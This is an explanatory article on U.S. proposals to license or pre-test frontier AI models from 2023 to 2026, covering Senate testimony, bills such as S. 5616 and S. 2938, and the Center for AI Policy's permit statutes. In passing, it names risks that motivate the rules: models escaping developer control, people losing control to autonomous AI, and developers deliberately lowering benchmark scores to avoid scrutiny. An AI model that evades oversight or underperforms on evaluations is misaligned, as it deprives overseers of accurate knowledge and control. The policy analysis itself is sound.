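# Frontier AI licensing and pre-deployment evaluation bills and model legislation in the United States, 2024 to 2026

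## What a license for an AI model would mean, and what was proposed in 2023

A license for an AI model is government permission that a developer must have before training the model, or before releasing it. No federal law in the United States requires one. Since 2023, members of Congress, advocacy groups, researchers and AI companies have drafted competing proposals for what must happen before frontier models reach the public. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Some proposals require an official's approval before release. Others have the government test a model without setting a standard it must meet, or rely on private auditors and a power to withdraw a dangerous model later. Opponents want no legal preconditions.

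### Why frontier models get rules of their own

Much safety law regulates specific uses. The rules for a hospital or a bank, for example, apply whether people or software do the work. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to take the same approach to AI by regulating its specific uses rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the risk to people is greatest (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

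Supporters of regulating the model as well argue that use-by-use rules arrive too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument at length and sets out three problems. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The first problem is that dangerous abilities can appear in a general-purpose model without anyone intending or noticing them. The second is that determined users can find ways around safeguards against misuse. The third is that once a model is out, it spreads to people whom no regulator can reach.

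The last of these claims has the clearest evidence. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build one. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on public websites within a week. The evidence for unexpected abilities is weaker. Anderljung and colleagues reported that some skills, such as unscrambling words, had improved suddenly as models grew, but acknowledged that other researchers dispute this. Their argument does not depend on sudden improvements, though, because users kept finding new abilities in models already on the market, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step. Customers can also add abilities by training a model further or connecting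 it to other software.

Their definition therefore includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because testing is meant to find out which ones do. It excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For example, one research group set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000 candidate poisons, including some known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such programs to more targeted law, partly because their developers know what they are building.

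### Training compute

A rule that applies before anyone has tested a model must identify the models it covers by something other than test results. Most of the later texts use training compute. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, like the miles on an odometer, rather than the speed at which they are done.

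The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues cited estimates that this was perhaps more than any model had needed by mid-2023. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill (S. 5616), uses the same figure to define the models it covers. The bill also covers data centers with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A data center of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A real training run would take longer because hardware doesn't sustain that maximum.

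Compute appeals to lawmakers as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to examine. Whether it singles out the right models is one of the main points on which the texts differ.

### Where a law can step in

The earliest requirements could apply before training. A developer might have to show that its security would keep thieves from copying the model's weights, or assess the risks of the training run.

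The next stage is internal use, when a company's staff and hired testers work with a finished model before any customer sees it. OpenAI spent more than six months at this stage with GPT-4. Anderljung and colleagues noted that some models may never be sold, because the developer uses them in-house to produce other things of value. A law that applies only from release does not cover those models. S. 5616 starts earlier, with standards for adversarial testing during development and for protecting the weights. But its pre-release review and the accompanying power to prohibit apply only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody.

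Regulating a model at release most resembles regulation in other industries. Lawmakers can also act after release, by requiring incident reports or ordering a model off the market. The developer can switch off a model that customers reach through its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and an order can't recover those copies.

### Approval, participation and the power to stop

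Under an approval rule, a developer cannot legally release a model until an official approves it. The United States regulates new prescription drugs this way. The manufacturer submits evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. An AI developer would likewise bear the burden of proof, meaning that it could not release a model if the evidence were inconclusive.

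A participation rule requires a developer to submit its model for testing before release. Refusing the test would break the law, but a developer whose model did badly could still release it. Restaurant inspections that produce a letter grade for the window work similarly. The owner has to let the inspector in, and a poor grade may drive away customers, but it does not by itself close the restaurant.

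Under a stop power, developers may release an AI model without prior approval, but officials may suspend it if they find it dangerous. If the evidence is inconclusive, officials cannot suspend the model. Car recalls in the United States work similarly. Carmakers sell new cars without asking the safety regulator first, and the regulator can order a recall when it finds a defect.

Real proposals mix these approaches. A licensing agency that can revoke licenses has both an approval rule and a stop power. S. 5616 is close to the border between the two. The developer must run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. A new office in the Commerce Department *may* then open a review, which it has 90 days to finish, and *may* prohibit deployment if it finds the risks insufficiently mitigated.

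Licenses also differ in whether they cover one product, as a drug approval does, or a whole firm, as a bank's license does. An AI company with a firm-wide license might release several models in a row without seeking approval again, so it is unclear from the word "licensing" alone whether each new model would need approval.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing entered the debate in Congress on May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, when Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He was chief executive of OpenAI, which would have needed a license itself. His written statement, Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain threshold of capabilities. With registration the government only learns that a model exists, while with licensing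 it can refuse the model. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman went further and proposed an approval rule, with a new agency to grant and revoke licenses, tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted this for the much more powerful systems to come, not for what models could do in 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, Altman called compute the easiest measure but said he would prefer to use capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents.

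Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, plus an agency with authority to "call things back". Several senators liked the general idea. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant, and Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the other supporters of a federal AI agency. But in Hendrix's transcript, Montgomery resists a new agency and grants only that some tools might need a license, and Hirono doubts that anyone could design a licensing scheme for such a broad technology.

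*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and supplied much of the detail that the hearing had lacked. Anderljung and colleagues described a deployment license, which a developer would keep only while it met safety standards, and a possible second license for development. They cited two precedents for the development license. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories holding dangerous pathogens must register with a federal program. They did not call for either license immediately. They wrote that licensing makes sense only for the highest-risk activities and where other approaches look inadequate, and that imposing it on the models then available could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that rules written too early might lock in poor standards, that an agency short of experts might fall under the industry's influence,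 and that regulation can entrench the largest firms.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced their own framework for AI legislation on September 8, 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as preserved in AGORA, has five headings, the first of which calls for a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body. The paragraph under that heading would require companies to register if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A license would require a company to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit applicants. The paragraph doesn't require an official to decide on each model before release. This seems closer to licensing companies than to approving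 each product, as regulators do with drugs, but the paragraph is too short to be sure.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, Inside Privacy reported. The frontier model bill that he and Hawley introduced in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), centers on testing rather than licensing. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By then, licensing had lost its best-known industry advocate, Altman. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 testimony with his return to the Senate in May 2025, when he asked for regulation that "does not slow us down".

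### Bills, drafts, outlines and model statutes

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to a committee. Most bills go no further because the committee never votes on them. The rest need a majority on the floor (in the Senate, usually after 60 votes to end debate), passage by the other chamber in identical wording, and then the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its supporters have to start over. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a science-policy bill tracker entry, lists the bill's introduction as the only action.

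The texts in this debate include bills, discussion drafts, outlines and model statutes. A discussion draft is written in full statutory language, but its sponsors circulate it for comment before introducing it, so it has no bill number or committee. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which runs to 269 pages according to American Action Forum. An outline states what a law should achieve and leaves the wording for later, as the framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley did. A model statute is a complete draft law that a private group writes for legislators to adopt in whole or in part, and it may have no sponsor. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published one in 2024 whose main provision was a permit requirement.

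California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm, but neither requires approval before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that Illinois has since approved a bill that makes outside evaluation mandatory. Drafters of the newest federal texts now have to decide how much of this state legislation to displace, which lawyers call preemption.

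Three federal proposals appeared within days of each other in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework to June 2, one day after a White House executive order and around the same time as the Obernolte-Trahan draft. The table lists them with the earlier texts.

| Date | Author | Kind of text | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Altman, for OpenAI | Senate testimony | Approval rule, with a license the agency can revoke |
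| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Research paper | Options, including a license to deploy and possibly one to develop |
| September 8, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley | Outline | License for companies, conditional on safety programs |
| 2024 | Center for AI Policy | Model statute | Approval rule, in the form of a permit |
| December 19, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan | Bill (S. 5616) | Required evaluation, with a power to prohibit deployment |
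| September 29, 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal | Bill (S. 2938) | Participation rule |
| June 1, 2026 | White House | Executive order | Voluntary testing before release |
| June 2, 2026 | OpenAI | Company blueprint | Federal adoption of recent and pending state laws |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft (Great American AI Act) | Duties on frontier developers, with preemption of state law |

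## Model statutes that require a permit: the Center for AI Policy drafts

The Center for AI Policy drafted a full licensing statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Under it, a developer of the most capable models would have needed federal permission at four stages: assembling the hardware, training the model, holding its weights and releasing it. The draft describes how an approval rule would work in far more detail than the two senators' 2023 outline.

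### The argument for a permit

In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies "lack the right incentives" to deal fully with the risks, so Congress has to step in. In a 2025 fundraising post, he listed the extreme risks he had in mind as bioweapons, "intelligence explosions" (AI systems rapidly building better AI systems) and people gradually losing control to AI. He added that most AI models don't significantly increase any of these risks.

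The same post makes the more practical argument that outside evaluators need more bargaining power. Some developers already hire them, but because no law requires it, the evaluators take whatever access they can get. They often have to rush and often test a preview version rather than the model customers will use. If an official could block a release over a poor audit, the developer would have a reason to hand over the real model and allow enough time.

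This seems the best reason to give someone the power to refuse, since a developer can ignore findings that have no consequences. But it only supports a permit for release. The earlier permits have to be justified by other dangers, such as thieves copying the weights or a model escaping its developer's control during training.

The 2024 draft also grew out of a 284-page Action Plan that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated about four weeks before the press release, says the draft corresponds to the plan's "Line of Effort 4", which covers a regulatory agency and legal liability. The Center praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs, but did not endorse every suggestion in the plan.

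### Sorting models by level of concern

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the draft clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). He supports most of its core ideas but has objections.

The draft sorts AI systems into four levels of concern. Low-concern systems have no capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and the draft requires nothing of their developers. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring such a capability. For example, it might turn out more powerful than its developer expected and speed up work on bioweapons or cyberattacks. A high-concern system already has a dangerous capability, or is so close to the frontier that nobody fully understands the threats it poses. The new agency would have a year to define the fourth level, "extremely high-concern." At first, training compute would separate low-concern systems from medium-concern ones.

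The developer of a medium-concern system doesn't need a permit but must register a training plan and then test the system every month. The plan states who is training the system, where, for what purpose, and the maximum compute they will use. If the system scores 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report the result, because the system now counts as high-concern. Mowshowitz was puzzled that the plan also had to include the system's final benchmark scores, which nobody can know before training starts.

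Jules Robins, the only person to answer Mowshowitz's public request for other readers, found a gap in the levels. A developer might train a powerful model for one narrow task, such as forecasting supply and demand, and end up with broad abilities anyway, because doing the task well might require modeling much of the world. Mowshowitz doubted that a narrow purpose would do much to lighten a developer's requirements under the draft, but agreed that the gap needed watching.

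### Four permits

High-concern systems need permits, and each permit is narrow.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of machines | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features declared in advance | Intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, a compute budget, protection against the model escaping |
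| Weights | One set of weights | Protection against theft, limits on who has access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final version, for a specified set of users | Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (reliably does what it should), plans to monitor it and shut it down, the risk that it spreads by itself or helps with bioweapons or hacking |

The training permit is the most unusual because the agency would have to judge a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet. The applicant predicts how the system's capabilities will develop and describes the company's response if training departs from that prediction, up to halting the run and telling the government. The draft also gives credit for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", which favors companies that have trained large models before.

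A developer has to apply again if it substantially changes the hardware, the model or the group of users, or if it adds a feature it left out of its training application. Mowshowitz couldn't tell what counts as a feature, and a company's lawyers would face the same vague wording. He asked Google's Gemini chatbot, whose answer included customized versions of a chatbot and possibly even a new button on the screen, but not a faster or more efficient model. He considers gains in speed and efficiency more relevant to safety than those features.

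The draft's list for deployment permits also includes a plan to prevent use of the system in places without adequate AI safety legislation. Mowshowitz objected that a developer with good precautions should be able to serve users anywhere. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* argued that if the danger is real, countries without such an agency could build the same systems themselves, and that the draft has no plan for diplomacy with them. No domestic permit requirement could resolve that second objection.

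### Who decides, and by what standard

A panel of three randomly selected judges would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The agency's head, called the Administrator, would appoint these human "AI Judges". The panel could approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. It would have 60 days to decide, although the draft allows for the agency having too few staff to meet that deadline.

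The draft doesn't set a passing score. The agency would write rules for scoring applications and update them at least once a year. Besides the items in the table, the score would reflect the applicant's plans for insurance and for detecting incidents, as well as its resources, abilities and reputation. Mowshowitz took this to mean that a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. He thought officials could use the reputation factor to lock out newcomers or to refuse someone they dislike (his example was Elon Musk). He was also uneasy about a developer spending heavily on a system without knowing whether its score would be high enough.

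Robins preferred clear safety requirements but admitted that they have drawbacks. A company that wants to get around a checklist usually can. If officials can't consider whether a company is acting in good faith, the rules have to be stricter for everyone to provide the same protection. The draft relies on officials' judgment instead, and Robins considered it heavily dependent on top officials who believe in the mission.

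A company that loses can appeal to a standing board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz called this "structurally backwards". He argued that criminal law gives defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake, whereas here the worst mistake is approving a dangerous model. He would rather set a lower standard for approval and allow only one attempt. Robins was happier with the structure, partly because a second official would have legal standing to challenge an agency head who wasn't cautious enough. That partly answers Mowshowitz, since companies would not be the only ones able to contest a decision. A LessWrong commenter wanted technical experts to decide the appeals, with judges only ensuring a fair process.

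### Fast tracks, conditions and open models

Developers of specialized systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The draft's examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz thought the decision should depend mainly on what a system can do, since its developer may be wrong or dishonest about how people will use it. He could see the point of a fast track for a company that only adapts an existing model to run a recommendation engine. The draft also has a grandfather clause for existing systems, and it waives application fees for research, fast-track and open-source applicants.

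The agency may make a permit conditional on outside audits, penetration testing (in which hired hackers attack the developer's systems), limits on computing use, or watermarks that identify AI output. If it leaves out any precaution on the draft's list, it has to explain why, so the draft favors more conditions. The agency may also require insurance, which Mowshowitz welcomed, but the Center never settled how much coverage a developer should have to carry.

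The draft is least convincing on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It requires the agency to consider their risks and benefits fairly and to make "no automatic determinations". But Mowshowitz concluded that an open model must fail five of the eight deployment criteria. The developer can't trace the users, keep the model out of particular countries, control later modifications or shut the model down, and users can train away its safe behavior. He therefore considers the draft an unacknowledged ban on open high-concern models. He supports such a ban and thinks any reasonable criteria would lead to one. If he is right, Congress would be leaving the decision to ban these models, one of the most disputed in AI policy, to a scoring panel.

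The agency would have 30 months to set deployment requirements for extremely high-concern systems. The draft lists factors for it to consider, including mathematical proof that a system is robustly aligned and findings that it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. Mowshowitz doubted that any system powerful enough for this category could satisfy the list with current methods. If he is right, the category would work as a ban for now, at a level of capability that the draft doesn't specify.

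### The agency and its rulemaking powers

The president would appoint the head of the new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the past three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These limits address the fear that the industry would capture its regulator, but they exclude many of the people who know the technology best. To offset this, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of normal base salary in many posts.

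Section 6, on rulemaking, drew the sharpest criticism. Mowshowitz at first relied on Gemini for this section and read the text only when Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute quoted it. Chilson called the draft the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career.

Chilson objected to how the draft handles checks on the agency's power. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major federal rule normally waits 60 days before taking effect, which gives Congress time to reject it. If Congress rejects a rule, the agency can't issue another that is "substantially the same". The draft lets the Administrator skip the wait if delay would create a major security risk, and Congress could still reject the rule afterward. Mowshowitz found that reasonable. But the draft also treats a rule as new if it changes one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected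 a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could bring it back with a fine of $1.2 million. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about this provision and wanted Congress to delete it.

The section also limits the courts. If the agency makes a definition or scoring rule stricter, a court may weaken the change only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so is safe or that the agency exceeded its authority. A LessWrong commenter called the section a "one-way ratchet" because the agency could tighten its rules almost freely but would have to make formal findings to loosen them. The same commenter counted about 50 measures with no precedent in federal law and suspected that most lacked precedent for good reasons. This last criticism may be more useful than Chilson's charge about the drafters' motives, because so many untested measures could fail in many ways even if every official acted in good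 faith.

Critics also objected to the severability clause, which sets out what courts should do if they find part of the law unconstitutional. Under most such clauses, a court strikes the unconstitutional part and keeps the rest, but this one would have judges amend that part so that it reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Matt Mittelsteadt read it as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz disagreed because the clause accepts constitutional limits and only has courts save what they can, though he was less sure that Congress can legally give judges this job.

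Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further and called the whole scheme an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the legal term for requiring the government's permission before someone speaks or publishes. Mowshowitz dismissed this as the sort of thing Cato always says, which may be fair but doesn't address the constitutional objection.

The mildest objection came from someone with political experience outside AI, whom Mowshowitz asked to read the draft without first sharing his own view. This reader thought it was professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but considered creating a new agency a serious mistake because an existing one could start work and enforce the rules sooner. The Center later moved partway toward that view. Congressional staff kept asking which department would host the new office, and the Center learned that the National Institute of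 Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, didn't want to enforce anything. The Center eventually settled on a new regulatory office inside the Commerce Department, as Senator Romney's bill also proposed.

### Hardware, liability and emergencies

The rest of the 2024 draft covers activity outside the permit process. The agency would track high-performance AI hardware to find large undeclared training runs. Robins pointed to recent Google research suggesting that developers might train a frontier model across many scattered machines, without a large, noticeable cluster. Mowshowitz took the possibility seriously but expected the method to remain too inefficient for the most dangerous models for some time.

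The liability section would let the government and people harmed by an AI system sue its developer. Developers would face strict liability, except for genuine errors, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. If several companies contributed to the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Courts could add punitive damages. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehavior. Mowshowitz supports liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

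Under the draft's criminal penalties, a developer that trains a model after the agency has refused a permit commits a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while one that uses or improves a frontier model without ever applying commits a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year. Mowshowitz noticed that this gives developers a reason not to apply. He also wanted a heavier penalty for deliberately lowering a model's benchmark scores to avoid scrutiny, which the draft treats as a misdemeanor.

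The emergency powers are the broadest part. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize weights, cut off access to hardware, halt all frontier AI work or take other steps to prevent an imminent major risk. Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers but asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat. He thought presidents would act anyway and preferred that a law set out how.

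### The 2025 rewrite

In April 2025 the Center published a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. Green-Lowe explained the rewrite by saying he wanted a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied on private auditors and needed less bureaucracy and administrative law. By then, Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress.

| Subject | 2024 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
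| Permission to release | Deployment permit | Kept |
| Who examines the model | Panels of appointed judges, with private evaluators helping | Private auditors, whose work a small federal office reviews |
| Systems covered | Some duties from medium concern upward | Only the largest general-purpose systems |
| Private lawsuits | Broad right to sue | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
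| Hardware | Permits for specific machines, plus tracking | Security standards and customer checks at the largest data centers, plus reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 AI chips in a quarter |
| Emergency powers | Suspension of permits, seizure of weights, moratorium | Kept, with compensation for innocent parties |

The 2025 draft kept the approval rule. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), an independent auditor must first confirm that the developer's safeguards are adequate. The new Frontier AI Administration then reviews the audit and may demand more safeguards before it issues a permit. Green-Lowe wrote that the office could block a release whenever an audit did not satisfy it. The rewrite moved most of the work to private firms but left the decision with the government. The office would still need enough experts to recognize a bad audit, so the draft keeps special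 hiring powers.

The narrower scope is probably the largest concession. Developers that spend less than $1 billion on training or build narrow AI with limited applications are exempt. These exemptions cover most of the companies that might have complained about the earlier draft's paperwork.

The Center's 2025 announcement mentions permits only for deployment. It also omits criminal penalties and whistleblower protection, which were among the six main provisions the Center announced in 2024. The 2025 announcement is a press release and may not cover everything in the statute, so the Center may not have dropped either provision.

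The Center kept the agency's power to update technical definitions. One critic complained that the draft's fixed compute figures would soon be out of date, as models grow and training becomes more efficient. The Center replied that the rulemaking section lets the Administrator change every technical threshold in the definition of a frontier system and related terms. That answers the complaint, but it also gives the Administrator the broad discretion that Chilson had attacked.

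Despite the concessions, the Center called the new version "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival, though it admitted that the draft was ambitious by the standards of Congress (*Model Legislation*, 2025). It also offered to help any office that wanted to use only a small part of the text, with or without credit.

### Other complete drafts

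Green-Lowe claimed in 2025, while asking for donations, that neither Congress nor any other organization had matched the Center for AI Policy's model statute. His comparisons were fair at the time, because the framework from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal was a single page and S. 2938 would not be introduced for months. He objected that Romney's S. 5616 dealt only with misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, not with AI systems that act against human interests on their own. The Center has since run out of money and stopped most of its work.

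No other safety group appears to have published a complete draft of a U.S. licensing statute. Several researchers have proposed licensing in plans and papers, but these do not include legal text.

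## Licensing plans by safety researchers

Safety researchers who propose licensing mostly agree that a developer should have to show its work is safe before going ahead. They disagree on whether the license should cover a data center, a training run, a finished model or the company itself.

### Why the developer should have to prove safety

The best-known version of the argument is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in final form in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The authors want developers of frontier models to write safety cases, as companies already do for aircraft and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that identifies the hazards, describes the precautions and shows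 that the system will stay within agreed limits. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, have experts and outside auditors check each case, and run its own tests. Developers would be liable if their claims proved false.

Bengio and colleagues would keep licensing in reserve, writing that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as autonomous ones that could evade human control. Rules would tighten automatically as models reached certain capabilities and loosen if progress slowed. They think safety cases could win support even from people who disagree about how advanced AI will become, because a developer can more easily show that a weaker system is safe.

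Most of the other plans share the argument that developers should bear the burden of proof because the harm may be irreversible, developers know more than regulators, and a check after release would come too late.

The claim about irreversible harm is the hardest to test because it mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could permanently lose control of autonomous AI, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about how such risks would arise. Skeptics point to earlier scares, such as the one over synthetic biology in 2010, when commentators feared that amateurs would build new pathogens at home (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, 2024). The worst predictions have not come true, but one false alarm is weak evidence about AI. Guha and colleagues also found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers on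 starting a pandemic as the chatbots of 2023, but that comparison doesn't show how much later models add.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions require confident evidence. That rule is reasonable for repairable harms, but if a harm is permanent, confident evidence may come only after it has happened. But how much caution this justifies depends on how likely the harm is, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that methods for assessing the risk were too new to produce good estimates.

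The claim that developers know more is easier to support. Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, writes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that machine learning expertise is concentrated in companies and universities and lacking in the federal government. On its own, this only supports making developers share what they know, which a registration or disclosure law could do without a license. Developers may also know less than the argument assumes. Smith points out that even the leading ones discover safety problems and new abilities after release. A regulator who demands proof of safety may therefore be asking for evidence that nobody has.

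A check after release comes too late if the developer publishes the model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Officials have more time if the model stays on the developer's servers. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration revoked public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, over security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What should be done*. Revoking access would not help if someone had already used a model to do serious damage. Release also has a safety benefit that a license could delay, because outside users find flaws that the developer missed, as Guha and colleagues note.

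### What would need a license

Smith's main reason for licensing the earlier stages is to prevent theft. If a data center has weak security, another country could steal a model while it is still in training, and denying a release license would not undo the theft. He uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith also considers a single license for release, with conditions on how the company trained the model. Companies would file fewer applications, but the government would have less chance to prevent a theft.

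The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) recommends requiring a license only for distribution, but it sets a higher standard. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, wants developers to prove a system's safety, security and "net public benefit". Independent auditors employed or accredited by the government could prohibit a release if they found a significant unresolved risk. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft leaves that decision to a federal office.

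The advocacy group ControlAI proposes three licenses in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated policy brief written before the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The three include a training license for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a compute license for cloud companies and data centers that exceed 10^17 operations per second. A data center running at that speed would take more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the compute license would cover many sites that are too small to train a frontier model alone.

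The brief's third license covers applications. A company building a product on a licensed model would declare the product's purpose and the sector where customers would use it. ControlAI wants to stop developers from getting approval for one narrow use of a model that can do many other things. Applications similar to ones already licensed would pass automatically, unless the model had gained significant new capabilities.

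ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, even in models too small to need a license, such as exceeding human intelligence in general tasks and improving or developing other AI systems. The ban on AI improving AI also appears in *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for at least 20 years. When the team behind the plan posted a summary on LessWrong, one reader thought this ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The team replied that it covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimization rather than from human programmers. Another reader answered that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. This objection seems strong, because Bengio and colleagues had already noted that developers were increasingly using AI to automate programming and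 chip design, so the ban would affect ordinary work at AI companies.

Some of the 2025 plans would introduce licensing more gradually. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies at first only notify the government before a frontier training run. As the risks grow, regulators could require companies to make a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually to get approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already require. According to the plan, this would add little work because companies already assess such risks when they plan a run. That reasoning is more convincing for sharing an assessment than for waiting for approval, which could leave very expensive hardware idle.

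Other proposals would build the license into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a cryptographic license, a digital code issued by an authority, to carry out a very large training run. A developer would get the code by passing an audit. The license could expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* goes further by proposing metering, in which each license allows a fixed amount of training or use. If the amounts were small, a model would need almost continuous permission to keep running. This would combine an approval rule with a power to stop models, but it would also let whoever issues the codes shut down the industry. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that several authorities could share that control.

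A license could also apply to the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that frontier regulation should focus on large developers rather than particular models, though it did not reject rules for models altogether. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licenses only for platforms with many users and large sales. Guha and colleagues objected that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a law based on market power could miss the next company like it. Spending on AI research would probably be a better basis for requiring a license, since developers spend the money before they have customers.

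### What the applicant would have to show

Most of the plans give little detail on how much evidence would be enough. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed answer in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator would list the kinds of catastrophe that concern it and set a maximum probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its work stays below every limit. Their example limits, which they stress are only illustrations, are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

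The approach comes from nuclear power. Designers of American reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. But engineers know how reactors fail, and the nuclear limit covers a defined period. In their examples, Wasil and colleagues don't specify whether 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, each year or the whole life of a company. Since researchers couldn't produce good risk estimates in 2024, no developer could have shown convincingly that it met such a limit.

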